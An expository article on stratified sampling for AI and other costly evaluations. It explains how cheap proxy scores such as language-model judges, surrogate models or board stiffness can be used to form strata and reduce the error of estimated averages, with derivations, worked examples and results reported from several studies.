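# Stratified allocation of evaluation items by cheap proxy scores

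## Estimating a score from a sample of items

Stratified allocation of evaluation items is a way to estimate an average accurately when each measurement is expensive. The items might be exam questions for a language model or boards in a timber yard, and the evaluator often has a cheap score for each one that roughly predicts the expensive result. The evaluator sorts the items by this score, divides the sorted list into groups, and measures a random sample from each group. Survey statisticians have used this method for most of a century, and evaluators of AI systems have adopted it more recently as their tests have become longer and more expensive. Its benefit is the gain in accuracy over picking items at random and ignoring the cheap score.

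### Pool, outcome and label budget

The *pool* is the full set of N items whose average the evaluator wants to know. Each item i has an *outcome* yᵢ, the result that the expensive measurement would give: a human grade, a verified answer, a breaking strength. One expensive measurement of one item is a *label*, whatever form it takes, and the *label budget* n is the number of labels the evaluator can pay for. The target is the average outcome over the whole pool:

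θ = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, frame the problem this way for human grading of language-model responses. They took collections that people had already graded in full, hid the grades, and revealed only those for the items each sampling procedure selected. They then checked each estimate against the true θ, calculated from the complete set of grades.

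Evaluators often label only part of a pool because labelling takes expert time. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations and had professionals compare models' work with that of human experts. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the team graded 220 of the tasks this way. With three samples per prompt and three graders per sample, each model still needed 1,980 comparisons, or roughly two thousand expert hours unless graders ranked several models' work in one sitting.

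AI agents, which are language models that work through a task by issuing commands over minutes or hours, can be expensive to run even before anyone grades their work. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 tasks and estimated the cost from public list prices, without the discounts that providers give for repeated text. Their estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was about $397 a task and $30,581 for the suite. Running a random 20 of the 77 tasks would reduce the expected cost to roughly $7,900. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a set of 20 long software-engineering tasks, a single trial can cost hundreds of dollars, and full sweeps with five runs per task cost tens of thousands.

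Other agent tests are far cheaper per run. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, or under two dollars each. The expense came from running nine models on nine benchmarks. Costs also vary within a single test. Astra cost an average of $664 per task it failed to solve and $101 per task it solved, so two samples with the same number of labels can cost quite different amounts. The standard theory is based on the number of labels and does not account for this variation.

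Some measurements destroy the specimen. A mill that tests boards by breaking them, for example, cannot test every board and still have any to sell. NIST, the US standards institute, lists destructive testing and the high cost of full inspection among the situations that lead to acceptance sampling, in which an inspector tests part of a lot and then accepts or rejects all of it. Estimating a score from a sample of items is a response to the same constraint, that testing every item is impractical, but acceptance sampling only decides whether to accept the lot and does not estimate its quality.

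### The error of a simple random sample

*Simple random sampling* gives every item the same chance of selection and does not use the proxy score. The evaluator labels the n selected items and reports the mean of their labels, ȳ. A different sample would give a somewhat different mean. The *standard error* is the standard deviation of ȳ across all possible samples of n items.

Take pass/fail outcomes, scored 1 and 0, in a pool so large that removing a few items hardly changes it. If a share p of the pool passes, one randomly drawn outcome has mean p. Its square also has mean p, since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, so its variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). The variances of n independent draws add up to n·p(1 − p), and dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n². That leaves

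SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

With 100 labels and a true success rate of 86%, the standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14 / 100), or about 3.5 percentage points. Roughly 95% of sample estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, here between 79% and 93%. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so 400 labels only halve it to 1.7 points, and reducing it to one point takes about 1,200.

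In practice p is not known beforehand, so Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, substitutes the observed success rate. Miller also warns against using the pass/fail formula for scores that can take values between 0 and 1, as the Llama 3 technical report did. The formula tends to overstate the error for such scores.

A pool of modest size calls for one refinement, because an item leaves no doubt about itself once someone has labelled it. Write f for the sampled fraction n/N, and let Iᵢ equal 1 if item i is in the sample and 0 if not, so that ȳ = Σ Iᵢyᵢ / n. Each Iᵢ has variance f(1 − f). Any two items compete for places in the sample, which gives their indicators a small negative covariance, −f(1 − f)/(N − 1). Adding up all the variance and covariance terms gives

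Var(ȳ) = (1 − n/N) · S² / n

where S² = Σ (yᵢ − θ)² / (N − 1) is the variance of the outcomes in the pool. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, use this expression as the baseline for their work on image classifiers. In the worked case, 100 labels from a pool of 1,000 give a standard error of 3.3 points, and 100 from a pool of 200 give 2.5. With every item labelled it falls to zero.

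Miller treats the questions in a test as draws from an imagined infinite population of questions, and wants the model's average over that population, which he takes as its underlying skill. Some error therefore remains even when every question in the test is labelled. Questions that share a reading passage also carry less information than the same number of unrelated questions. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, allowing for shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. Neither point affects the average over a fixed pool with settled outcomes, where the only randomness is in which items the evaluator draws, but the result then applies only to that pool.

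### Bias, variance and mean squared error

The standard error describes scatter. An estimate can also miss in the same direction on every draw, and its *bias* is the gap between its average over all draws and the true value. *Mean squared error* (MSE), the average squared distance between estimate and truth, takes in both:

MSE = variance + bias²

The mean of a simple random sample is unbiased, so its MSE equals its variance, which is about 12 squared percentage points for the 100 human labels in the worked case. Suppose the evaluator instead has an automatic grader mark the whole pool, and it passes 91% of responses where people would pass 86%. This estimate has no sampling variance, but its five-point bias gives it an MSE of 25, about twice that of the human sample. If the grader were off by only three points, its MSE would be 9, lower than that of the human sample. The evaluator cannot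 tell which case applies without human labels. This is a good reason to use the automatic grades to organise the human sample, and to average only the human outcomes.

### Sensitivity

Most evaluations test whether a new model version differs from the old one, or whether a system differs from a required standard. *Sensitivity* here means the smallest difference that an evaluation can reliably detect, which statisticians call the minimum detectable effect. By convention, the evaluator declares a difference only when the estimated difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance 5% of the time if there were no true difference. Detection is conventionally considered reliable if a true difference of the stated size would meet this threshold in 80% of samples. This probability is called power.

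A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors is too small for this. Half of the estimates would fall below the bar, so the power would be only 50%. To reach 80%, the true difference must lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the bar, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean. Hence

sensitivity ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

The standard error in this rule is that of the difference. When a score from 100 labels is compared with a fixed requirement, the standard error is 3.5 points, and the smallest gap the evaluation can reliably detect is just under 10 points. When two systems with success rates near 86% are each scored on their own independent sample of 100, the variances add, so the standard error rises to 4.9 points and the smallest reliably detectable gap rises to about 14. Running both systems on the same items usually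 makes smaller gaps detectable. For one such case, Miller calculates that reliably detecting a 3-point gap takes about 969 questions under assumed variances.

Reducing any part of the noise improves sensitivity. In another of Miller's examples, 198 questions with one answer per question from each model give a sensitivity of 13.2 points, and ten answers per question improve it to 7.5. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that neither the model nor the questions became more accurate.

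Published tests differ widely in the smallest difference they can detect. Using the same conventions of 5% significance and 80% power, *MedHELM* (2025), a collection of medical tests for language models, reports values from 0.008 on its PatientInstruct test to 0.087 on N2C2. A leaderboard can rank systems more finely than its data allow. When *evalci* (2026) re-analysed a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) had earlier found the same weakness in human evaluation, where most of the designs it examined had too few items or raters. Low power also distorts the results that reach significance, because a small true difference does so only when chance has exaggerated it, and chance sometimes reverses its direction.

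### Proxy scores

An evaluator who cannot get more labels can still try to choose better items to label. A *proxy score* is an easily obtained number, correlated with the outcome, that the evaluator has for every item before measuring any outcome.

Sometimes the tested model supplies the proxy score. An image classifier attaches a probability to the label it picks, and Fogliato and colleagues used that probability to forecast whether the label was right. They got better forecasts from a *surrogate model*, a second model whose answers or uncertainty stand in for those of the tested model. A surrogate is normally the cheaper of the two models, but theirs was larger and more accurate than the classifier, which makes sense when human annotation is the main expense.

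A *judge* is a language model that grades responses cheaply in place of a human. Liu and colleagues used a Mistral model and a Qwen model as judges to estimate the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss for each pair of responses. The proxy was the win probability plus half the tie probability, averaged over both orders of the pair because a judge's output can depend on which response comes first. Judges can agree fairly closely with people. The automated grader that Patwardhan and colleagues trained for GDPval matched human experts 66% of the time, while experts matched one another 71% of the time, but they still recommend human grading over it.

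If earlier models have been scored on the same items, their scores can be used to measure difficulty. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) defines an item's difficulty as one minus the average score of those models on it, so a question that eight out of ten earlier models answered correctly has difficulty 0.2. Difficulty correlates negatively with success, but it still works as a proxy because items can be sorted in either order. Text length is a cruder proxy that takes almost no computation. If a model tends to miss more clauses in longer contracts, a contract's word count can serve as a proxy for how well the model summarises it, though an evaluator would want to confirm that tendency in past data before relying on it.

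Physical specimens often allow a nondestructive test before the destructive one. For example, a machine can measure a board's stiffness without breaking it. Teitsma (1966), in *Strength Properties of Machine Graded Lumber*, found a correlation of about 0.70 between stiffness and breaking strength, and concluded that machine grading did not reliably predict a board's ultimate strength. That is a serious problem for grading, because a builder depends on each beam. It is acceptable for an evaluator who samples, because stiff boards only need to be stronger on average than flexible ones.

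### Two decisions

Designers can use a proxy to decide which items receive the expensive measurement. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a typical case where a language model has scored every item, human reviewers will see only some of them, and the designer must choose what share of each group to send to the reviewers.

The other use of proxy scores is to assign items to the conditions of a comparison. Someone testing two timber preservatives can treat each board with only one of them. If they pair boards of similar stiffness and toss a coin within each pair, one preservative is less likely to get the sounder boards by luck.

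Random selection and random assignment can both begin by sorting items on the same score, so they are easy to confuse. Random selection makes the labelled items representative of the pool, while random assignment makes the conditions comparable with each other. If a mill had put its best timber into one of its preservative tanks, even a random sample of the treated boards would not show which preservative is better. An experiment can also use a proxy for selection alone. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) describes the MORE study, in which researchers split each treatment arm into four groups by the quality scores that a language model had predicted, then sampled from those groups.

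Selection within groups comes from survey statistics, where the items were households or farms and the readily available information about them often came from a census. Jerzy Neyman set out the theory of stratified random sampling in a paper he read to the Royal Statistical Society in 1934. Its rule for dividing a sample among the groups is now called Neyman allocation. Fogliato and colleagues regard efficient model evaluation as essentially the same problem.

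## Sampling within groups of similar proxy score

Stratified random sampling uses the proxy scores before any expensive measurement takes place. The evaluator goes through five steps:

1. Compute the proxy score of every item in the pool.
2. Sort the items by score and cut the sorted list into H strata. If stratum h holds N_h items, its share of the pool is W_h = N_h / N.
3. Divide the label budget among the strata. Under *proportional allocation*, stratum h receives n_h = n·W_h labels, rounded to a whole number.
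4. Draw n_h items at random from each stratum, with equal chances, and label them.
5. Average the labels in each stratum to get ȳ_h, and combine these averages into the *stratified mean*, θ̂ = W₁ȳ₁ + W₂ȳ₂ + … + W_Hȳ_H.

The statistician W. Edwards Deming, in *Boundaries of Statistical Inference*, compared one form of the method to dividing a container of apples into layers, mixing each layer and sampling from it. For evaluation items, the layers are ranges of the proxy score, and random numbers replace the mixing.

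Suppose again that a pool of 1,000 questions has a true success rate of 86%, and that a proxy divides it into 800 easy questions, which the model gets right 95% of the time, and 200 hard ones, which it gets right 50% of the time. With 100 labels, the evaluator draws 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. If the model gets 78 of the 80 and 9 of the 20 right, the stratified mean is 0.8 × 0.975 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.87, one percentage point above the true rate.

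Under proportional allocation, this estimate equals the plain average of the 100 labels. The weights matter when the strata receive labels in other proportions. An evaluator who labelled 50 easy and 50 hard questions would get a plain average of around 72.5%, because hard questions would make up half the sample but only a fifth of the pool. Weighting the two stratum averages by 0.8 and 0.2 brings the expected estimate back to 86%.

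*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) checks an automatic judge against experts. For each of the judge's scores, it samples 15 items from each of nine models, spread evenly over the judge's output levels so that borderline cases are well represented. The paper notes that the resulting agreement figures describe the validation sample, not the benchmark's raw output. Estimating agreement on the raw output would require weighting each level by its share of that output.

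### Why a poor proxy does not bias the estimate

Write θ_h for the true average outcome in stratum h. Every item belongs to exactly one stratum, so the pool average is the weighted average of the stratum averages, θ = Σ W_hθ_h. Within a stratum the evaluator takes a simple random sample, and the mean of such a sample equals θ_h on average over repeated draws. Therefore

E[θ̂] = Σ W_h E[ȳ_h] = Σ W_h θ_h = θ

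This argument holds even if the proxy's relation to the outcome is weak, absent or the reverse of what the evaluator expected. The weights are exact because the evaluator has a score for every item and can count the items in each stratum. The evaluator can even form the strata with scores from an overly lenient automatic grader, since only human-graded outcomes enter the average.

Survey statisticians relied on this property when their information about a population was bad. Deming pointed out in *Sampling in a Government Statistical System* (1953) that an obsolete census or an old city directory can be very helpful in designing a sample, and that its errors and omissions need not cause bias. With poor information, a larger sample is needed to reach the same accuracy.

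The argument above requires the evaluator to fix the strata and the number of labels for each before seeing any outcomes, and to draw the items at random. If the evaluator moves a boundary after noticing a run of failures, the outcomes influence their own weights and the argument no longer holds.

Hand-picking "representative" items breaks the second condition. An expert might choose 100 questions that match the pool in subject and length but avoid the awkwardly worded ones, where the model often fails. If the set then has 10 hard questions instead of 20, the expected score is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.50, or 90.5%, which is 4.5 points too high. Labelling 400 questions chosen the same way would halve the random error but would not reduce this 4.5-point bias. The expert also couldn't detect the bias from the data.

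Kalton (2023), in *Probability vs. Nonprobability Sampling*, describes an early twentieth-century debate between random selection and purposive selection, the deliberate choice of groups of units, and credits Neyman (1934) with shifting it strongly towards random methods. According to *Sample survey theory and methods*, Neyman showed that a large enough random sample gives confidence intervals whose error rate stays within a chosen limit "whatever the unknown properties of the population". The Italian statisticians Gini and Galvani had advocated samples that match the population on known characteristics. Later work combined this matching with random selection.

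Purposive selection is still common in AI evaluation, where an algorithm often picks a small fixed subset of a benchmark, called a *coreset*, to represent the whole. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) describes one method that concentrates on questions of medium difficulty. A model's average score on such a subset is not an estimate of its average on the full pool. A regression fitted to earlier models can predict the pool average from the subset average, but only to the extent that the new model resembles the earlier ones.

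Checking a coreset only by its overall score can also be misleading, because having too many questions on one capability and too few on another can produce errors that cancel out in the total. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) therefore measures the error for each capability as well as for the whole benchmark.

### How stratification reduces the error

An unbiased estimate with a useless proxy would be no improvement on simple random sampling. The gain depends on how far apart the strata are in their average outcomes. Each item's distance from the pool average splits into its distance from its own stratum's average and that average's distance from the pool average:

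yᵢ − θ = (yᵢ − θ_h) + (θ_h − θ)

Squaring both sides and adding up over the pool produces a cross term, which vanishes because the deviations from a stratum's average sum to zero within that stratum. When the strata are reasonably large, the result is

S² ≈ Σ W_h S_h² + Σ W_h (θ_h − θ)²

The sum containing S_h² is the *within-stratum variance*. The other sum is the *between-stratum variance*, which measures how much the stratum averages differ. Both contribute to the error of a simple random sample.

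In a stratified sample the draws in different strata are independent, so the variance of the stratified mean is the sum of W_h² (1 − n_h/N_h) S_h² / n_h over the strata. Under proportional allocation n_h is n·W_h, which cancels one factor of W_h and makes the sampled fraction the same everywhere:

Var(θ̂) = (1 − n/N) · Σ W_h S_h² / n

Proportional stratification removes the between-stratum variance from the variance of the estimate. Since the between-stratum variance cannot be negative, proportional stratification is never noticeably worse than simple random sampling. Very small strata and rounding can make it slightly less precise when the stratum averages are nearly equal.

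For the pool of easy and hard questions, the two parts are

within: 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.0880

between: 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.86)² + 0.2 × (0.50 − 0.86)² = 0.0324

They add up to 0.1204, the variance of a single randomly drawn outcome (0.86 × 0.14). With 100 labels from a large pool, proportional allocation lowers the standard error from 3.5 points to √(0.0880/100), or 3.0 points. The smallest reliably detectable gap from a fixed requirement falls from just under 10 points to about 8.3. A simple random sample would need about 137 labels to reach the same standard error.

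Proportional allocation reduces the standard error by controlling how many hard questions enter the sample. In a simple random sample of 100, that number averages 20, with a standard deviation of 4. Each hard question that replaces an easy one lowers the expected score by 0.45 points, so variation in the number of hard questions alone contributes 4 × 0.45 = 1.8 points of standard error. Proportional allocation removes this source of error by fixing the number at 20, but which 20 hard questions are drawn is still random.

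Even with success rates as far apart as 95% and 50%, stratifying reduces the variance by only 27%, because a single pass or fail is noisy even when the evaluator knows the item's difficulty exactly. The hard fifth of the pool contributes over half of the remaining variance, which is why an evaluator might give some strata more than their proportional share of the sample.

### Where to cut the sorted list

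Proportional allocation leaves only the within-stratum variance, so the best strata are those whose outcomes are most alike. The evaluator does not know the outcomes and has to place the cuts using the proxy. Fogliato and colleagues worked out when this is enough. Suppose the proxy ẑᵢ is the probability that item i passes, given everything known about the item. The within-stratum variance that the evaluator should then expect is approximately

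(1/N) Σ ẑᵢ(1 − ẑᵢ) + Σ W_h Var_h(ẑ)

where Var_h(ẑ) is the variance of the proxy scores inside stratum h. The left-hand sum is the coin-toss noise of the individual items, and it stays the same however the evaluator groups them. The cuts affect only the right-hand sum. *K-means*, a standard clustering method, aims to minimise exactly this quantity, so the optimal strata under proportional allocation are those that solve the k-means problem on the proxy.

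The usual algorithm starts with H provisional centres, assigns every item to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its items, and repeats until nothing changes. With a single score per item, the groups are intervals, and each boundary lies halfway between two neighbouring group averages.

An older method addresses the related problem of where to place the cuts when Neyman allocation will set the number of labels in each group. Tore Dalenius derived equations for the best boundaries in 1950, but they are hard to solve because they contain means and standard deviations that depend on the boundaries. Later that decade, he and Joseph Hodges published an approximation that needs only a histogram. The evaluator divides the score range into many narrow classes, takes the square root of the number of items in each, and places the cuts so that these roots have about the same sum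 in every group.

*Quantile bins* are simpler still, since each holds the same number of items, and none can turn out too small to sample. They depend only on the order of the scores, so a distorted scale does no harm if the proxy still ranks items well. However, when many items share a score, a boundary may have to split them between bins.

The rules give different cuts when the scores bunch together. For example, 1,000 items might have these item counts in successive tenths of the scale from 0 to 1: 16, 16, 25, 25, 36, 49, 64, 144, 225 and 400. The square roots of the counts are 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 12, 15 and 20, which sum to 86. For four strata, the Dalenius–Hodges cuts should fall near running totals of 21.5, 43 and 64.5, and the nearest class boundaries are at scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the proxy is accurate and scores are evenly spread within each tenth, the three rules compare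 as follows under proportional allocation.

| Rule | Cuts | Items per stratum | Reduction in MSE against simple random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile bins | 0.71, 0.86, 0.94 | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 22.0% |
| Dalenius–Hodges | 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 118, 113, 369, 400 | 25.5% |
| K-means | 0.37, 0.65, 0.86 | 74, 128, 299, 499 | 26.1% |

Quantile bins do worst here because their lowest stratum mixes items that have almost no chance of success with items that usually succeed, while two of the four bins cover little more than the top tenth of the scale. But the whole difference is about four percentage points. Hedlin (2000), in *A Procedure for Stratification by an Extended Ekman Rule*, notes that the Dalenius–Hodges cuts depend on the number of narrow classes the evaluator starts with, and that no theory gives the best number. He adds that this may matter little in practice because the variance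 is usually flat around its minimum. An evaluator can reasonably choose whichever rule is easiest to carry out.

### Results on image classifiers

Fogliato and colleagues tested the method on CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions and can therefore classify images without task-specific training. They estimated the accuracy of a small version, ViT-B/32, on 34 image-recognition tasks that already had correct labels, using 100 labels for each estimate. They used k-means to form ten strata, a number they describe as arbitrary, and compared the MSE with that of a simple random sample of the same size.

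The strata came from three kinds of information. One was the small model's confidence in its own answer. Another was the probability that their surrogate model, the larger ViT-L/14, gave to that same answer. The remaining option was to ignore confidence and cluster the images by their *embeddings*, the lists of numbers with which the small model represents them. Under proportional allocation, the task-by-task results in the supplement by Fogliato and colleagues come to this:

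| Basis for the strata | Median MSE relative to simple random sampling | Range over 34 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Image embeddings | 0.96 | 0.47 to 1.03 |
| The model's own confidence | 0.76 | 0.57 to 1.02 |
| The larger model's scores | 0.61 | 0.18 to 1.02 |

Embeddings describe what an image looks like, which is mostly unrelated to whether the classifier gets it right. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, was one of the exceptions. Strata based on embeddings cut the MSE to 0.47 of the baseline, compared with 0.66 for strata based on the model's own confidence. Images of the same digit tend to have similar embeddings, so embeddings would work well here if the model failed mainly on particular digits. The larger model's scores did better than either, at 0.18.

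The main paper reports gains of up to tenfold, but the supplement's gains under proportional allocation are smaller. The best is the 0.18 on MNIST, a gain of about 5.6 times. Reaching 0.11, a gain of about nine times, required unequal allocation. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the main paper reports roughly tenfold savings, while the supplement's figure under proportional allocation is about 0.4, a gain of 2.5 times. The typical gain was smaller still, with a median of 0.61, which means that 100 stratified labels were as informative as about 160 random ones.

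On 11 of the 34 tasks, even the larger model's scores reduced the MSE by less than 10%. Most of these tasks involved identifying something other than the kind of object in the picture, such as the object's position, orientation or distance from the camera. On one of them, DMLab Frames, the proxy scores of correctly and wrongly classified images mostly overlapped, so sorting by score could not separate the two groups. Gains tended to be larger on tasks where the classifier was more accurate.

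A proxy can also become less useful when the data change. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained one classifier on wildlife photographs and another on microscope images of cells, then evaluated each on data like its training data and on data from new sources. Stratification generally helped less on the new sources. The stratified mean stays unbiased there, but an evaluator who planned a small sample based on earlier gains would get a less accurate estimate than expected.

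### Results on human grades

People's preferences between two chatbot responses are less predictable than image classifications, which have clear right answers. Liu and colleagues (October 2026) tested stratification on both preferences and a more factual kind of judgement. Three of their datasets record which of two responses people preferred: AlpacaFarm with 648 pairs, Chatbot Arena with 2,870, and HelpSteer3 with 2,017. A fourth, AttributedQA, contains 19 question-answering systems' responses to the same 1,000 questions. Human graders decided whether the evidence each system cited supported its answer, and an existing automatic checker called AutoAIS supplied the proxy.

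The main comparison used labels for a quarter of each pool, ten quantile bins and proportional allocation. Some pools had natural groups, such as the coding, general, multilingual and science tasks in HelpSteer3, where the researchers made ten bins within each group. Their baseline used the same number of labels, allocated in proportion to the sizes of the natural groups, but ignored the proxy scores. Because they had every human grade, they could calculate both designs' MSE exactly from the variance formulas, without simulation.

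Leaving out the score strata raised the MSE on every preference dataset. With the Mistral judge as the proxy, the increase was 7% on Chatbot Arena, 22% on AlpacaFarm, and 42% on HelpSteer3. With the Qwen judge, which scored the same responses, the increases were 16%, 40%, and 62%. The choice of proxy therefore mattered a good deal, even between two general-purpose language models.

For HelpSteer3 with the Qwen judge, the baseline would need about 708 labels to match the accuracy that the stratified design achieved with 504, which is 40% more. This increase is smaller than the 62% difference in MSE because the sample is a large part of the pool, so each additional label also noticeably shrinks the unlabeled remainder.

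The gains on AttributedQA were much larger. Without score strata, the MSE was 48% higher for one system and almost three times as high for another. Whether a cited passage supports an answer is a narrower question than which of two responses is better, and the automatic checker predicted it well for some systems. For a system called RTR-2, outcomes did not vary within any of the five lowest-scoring strata, so half of its pool contributed nothing to the sampling error.

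Liu and colleagues tested whether spreading the sample across ten bins was enough to explain the gains. They shuffled the proxy scores among the items, so that the bins had no connection with the outcomes, and repeated this 100 times for each dataset and judge. The average MSE was between 0.999 and 1.001 times the baseline. Giving every item the same score and forming the bins at random had the same result. The variance formula predicts this for strata with nearly equal averages, and the result confirms that the gains came from the information in the scores.

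The HelpSteer3 figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the dataset's publishers removed pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed before releasing it, and those pairs are probably the hardest for a judge to predict. Results on unfiltered responses may be closer to those for AlpacaFarm or Chatbot Arena.

### How many strata to use

Adding strata makes the scores within each one more alike, but the benefit soon levels off. In the imaginary pool of 1,000 bunched scores, two k-means strata reduce the MSE by 20% and four reduce it by 26%. With an accurate proxy, even unlimited strata could not reduce it by more than 28%, because the coin-toss noise of the individual items would remain.

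This small benefit must be weighed against the number of labels available for each stratum. One label is not enough to estimate how much outcomes vary within a stratum, so a design that has to report a standard error normally needs at least two labels per stratum, or at least 2H labels for H strata.

Liu and colleagues ran into this limit on HelpSteer3. Ten bins in each of four task groups make 40 strata, and with a budget of 100 labels, 30 of the strata received exactly two. The other ten shared the remaining 40 labels, less than their proportional share. Weighting keeps the estimate unbiased, but the minimum moves labels from large strata to small ones without regard to accuracy. With the Qwen judge's scores, the MSE relative to sampling by task group alone was 0.697 with two bins per group, 0.623 with five and 0.640 with ten. The order was the same with the Mistral judge's scores. At 50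 labels the ten-bin design was impossible, since two labels per stratum would have required 80.

More bins can reduce error even when the budget is small. With 50 labels per system, ten bins gave a lower MSE than five for all 19 AttributedQA systems. Each system forms a single group, so ten bins still leave five labels per bin. The choice of bin count should therefore depend on the number of labels per stratum after every subdivision, including those by topic or language that an evaluator adds for other reasons.

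This also explains why the published advice differs. Fogliato and colleagues recommend as many strata as possible, but their theory assumes large strata and their experiments averaged ten labels per stratum. Liu and colleagues suggest trying five to ten bins, and fewer when labels are scarce. If the evaluator is unsure, fewer bins are safer. On HelpSteer3 with the Qwen judge, going from no score bins to two removed 30% of the MSE, and going from two to five removed only another 7% of the original MSE.

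## How strong the correlation must be

With the same number of strata and labels, stratification cut the error more than fivefold on one image task and not at all on others. The difference came from how well the proxy predicted the outcome. Under a few simplifying assumptions, the correlation ρ between proxy and outcome is enough to calculate the gain in advance.

### The gain for a given correlation

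Suppose that an item's outcome is a straight-line function of its proxy score plus an error unrelated to the score:

yᵢ = a + b·xᵢ + eᵢ

If the outcomes have variance σ², the straight-line part has variance ρ²σ² and the errors have variance (1 − ρ²)σ². Suppose also that the scores spread evenly over their range, and that the evaluator cuts this range into H strata of equal width. Each stratum covers 1/H of the range. The variance of evenly spread numbers is proportional to the square of their range, so within a stratum the straight-line part keeps only 1/H² of its variance. The errors keep all of theirs, because they have nothing to do with the score. Under proportional allocation, with a pool much larger than the sample, the variance of the stratified mean is therefore

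Var(θ̂) = (σ²/n) · [ (1 − ρ²) + ρ²/H² ]

A simple random sample of the same size has variance σ²/n, so the bracket is the share of that variance which remains after stratification.

| Correlation ρ | 2 strata | 5 strata | 10 strata | Unlimited strata | Random labels worth 100 stratified labels (5 strata) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 93% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 109 |
| 0.5 | 81% | 76% | 75% | 75% | 132 |
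| 0.7 | 63% | 53% | 51% | 51% | 189 |
| 0.9 | 39% | 22% | 20% | 19% | 450 |

The gain follows ρ² because variance is measured in squared units. At ρ = 0.3, the predictable part of the outcome has 30% of the outcome's standard deviation but only 9% of its variance. Doubling the correlation quadruples the variance that stratification can remove. Even a correlation of 0.5, which may be considered good in a validation study, reduces the number of labels needed by only about a quarter.

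Real data in Cochran's *Sampling Techniques* (1977) can be used to check the formula. Cochran divided 64 large American cities into two strata by their 1920 populations, the 16 largest and the other 48, to estimate their combined population in 1930. A proportional sample of 24 cities had about 34% of the variance of a simple random sample. The correlation between the 1920 and 1930 populations, calculated from his table, is 0.94, and with that correlation the formula also gives 34% for two strata. The close agreement is partly luck, since the city sizes bunch at the low end and the strata are unequal.

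A bell-shaped proxy does slightly worse than an evenly spread one because its outer strata cover long tails. Five equal-sized strata leave 10% of a normal proxy's own variance within them, compared with 4% for a uniform proxy. At ρ = 0.7, the remaining share rises from 53% to 56%. Stratifying by stiffness could therefore save nearly half of the boards a mill would otherwise break, if the timber is like that in Teitsma's study, where stiffness and strength correlated at about 0.70.

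The formula can also be used in reverse to get a rough estimate of the correlation from a measured gain. Fogliato and colleagues' median ratio of 0.61 with their larger model corresponds to ρ ≈ 0.63, and their best ratio, 0.18 on MNIST, to ρ ≈ 0.91. In the study by Liu and colleagues, ignoring the Mistral judge's scores raised the MSE on Chatbot Arena by 7%, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.26.

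### Why more strata cannot rescue a weak proxy

Increasing the number of strata, H, shrinks only the term ρ²/H². The other term, 1 − ρ², is variation among items with the same score, which stratifying by score cannot reduce. At ρ = 0.3, going from two strata to an unlimited number reduces the remaining variance from 93% to 91%. At ρ = 0.9, the same change halves it. Fine strata are therefore mainly useful with a good proxy.

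If a proxy correlates only weakly with the outcome, an evaluator can add a second one. *On the Effect of Stratification When Two Stratifying Variables Are Used* (1977) extends the calculation to two proxies, assuming that the outcome depends linearly on both. The variance then depends on the number of strata, the joint distribution of the proxies and the correlation of each with the outcome. An evaluator can get much the same benefit by regressing past outcomes on both proxies and stratifying on the predicted score.

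A second proxy adds less the more it duplicates the first. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome. If they are uncorrelated with each other, their combined prediction has a correlation of 0.71 with the outcome, and the share of variance that stratification can remove doubles from 25% to 50%. If they have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, as two similar language-model judges might, the combined correlation is only 0.53. Adding text length to a judge's score could therefore help more than adding another judge, even if length alone is a poor predictor.

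### The ceiling for pass/fail outcomes

Pass/fail outcomes limit the correlation that even an excellent proxy can reach. Suppose the proxy is a perfectly *calibrated* probability, meaning that exactly 70% of the items with a score of 0.7 pass, and likewise at every other score. Suppose also that the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Half of the pool then passes, so a single outcome has variance 1/4.

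Within a very narrow stratum around score p, the outcomes still have variance p(1 − p). Averaged over all scores from 0 to 1, this is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The total variance is 1/4, so even an unlimited number of strata removes only a third of it. The corresponding correlation is √(1/3), or about 0.58. A correlation of 0.55 between a probability score and a pass/fail outcome therefore does not necessarily mean that the score is poor.

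This ceiling depends on how widely the probabilities vary. If half of the items have a 10% chance of passing and the other half a 90% chance, two strata remove 64% of the variance. If the chances are spread evenly between 40% and 60%, even perfect forecasts remove just over 1%. In general, the share of variance that remains is the average variance of the outcome given everything known about the item, divided by its total variance. Fogliato and colleagues derive this rule in a slightly different setting. To remove more than a third of the variance in a pool with an average near one-half, the forecasts must lie closer to 0 and 1 than they would if spread evenly across that range.

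The overall success rate predicts little about how much stratification helps. Simple random sampling is about equally noisy on two of the image tasks, Stanford Cars and DMLab Frames. With strata based on the larger model's scores, the variance was 34% of the simple random sampling variance on Stanford Cars and 101% on DMLab Frames.

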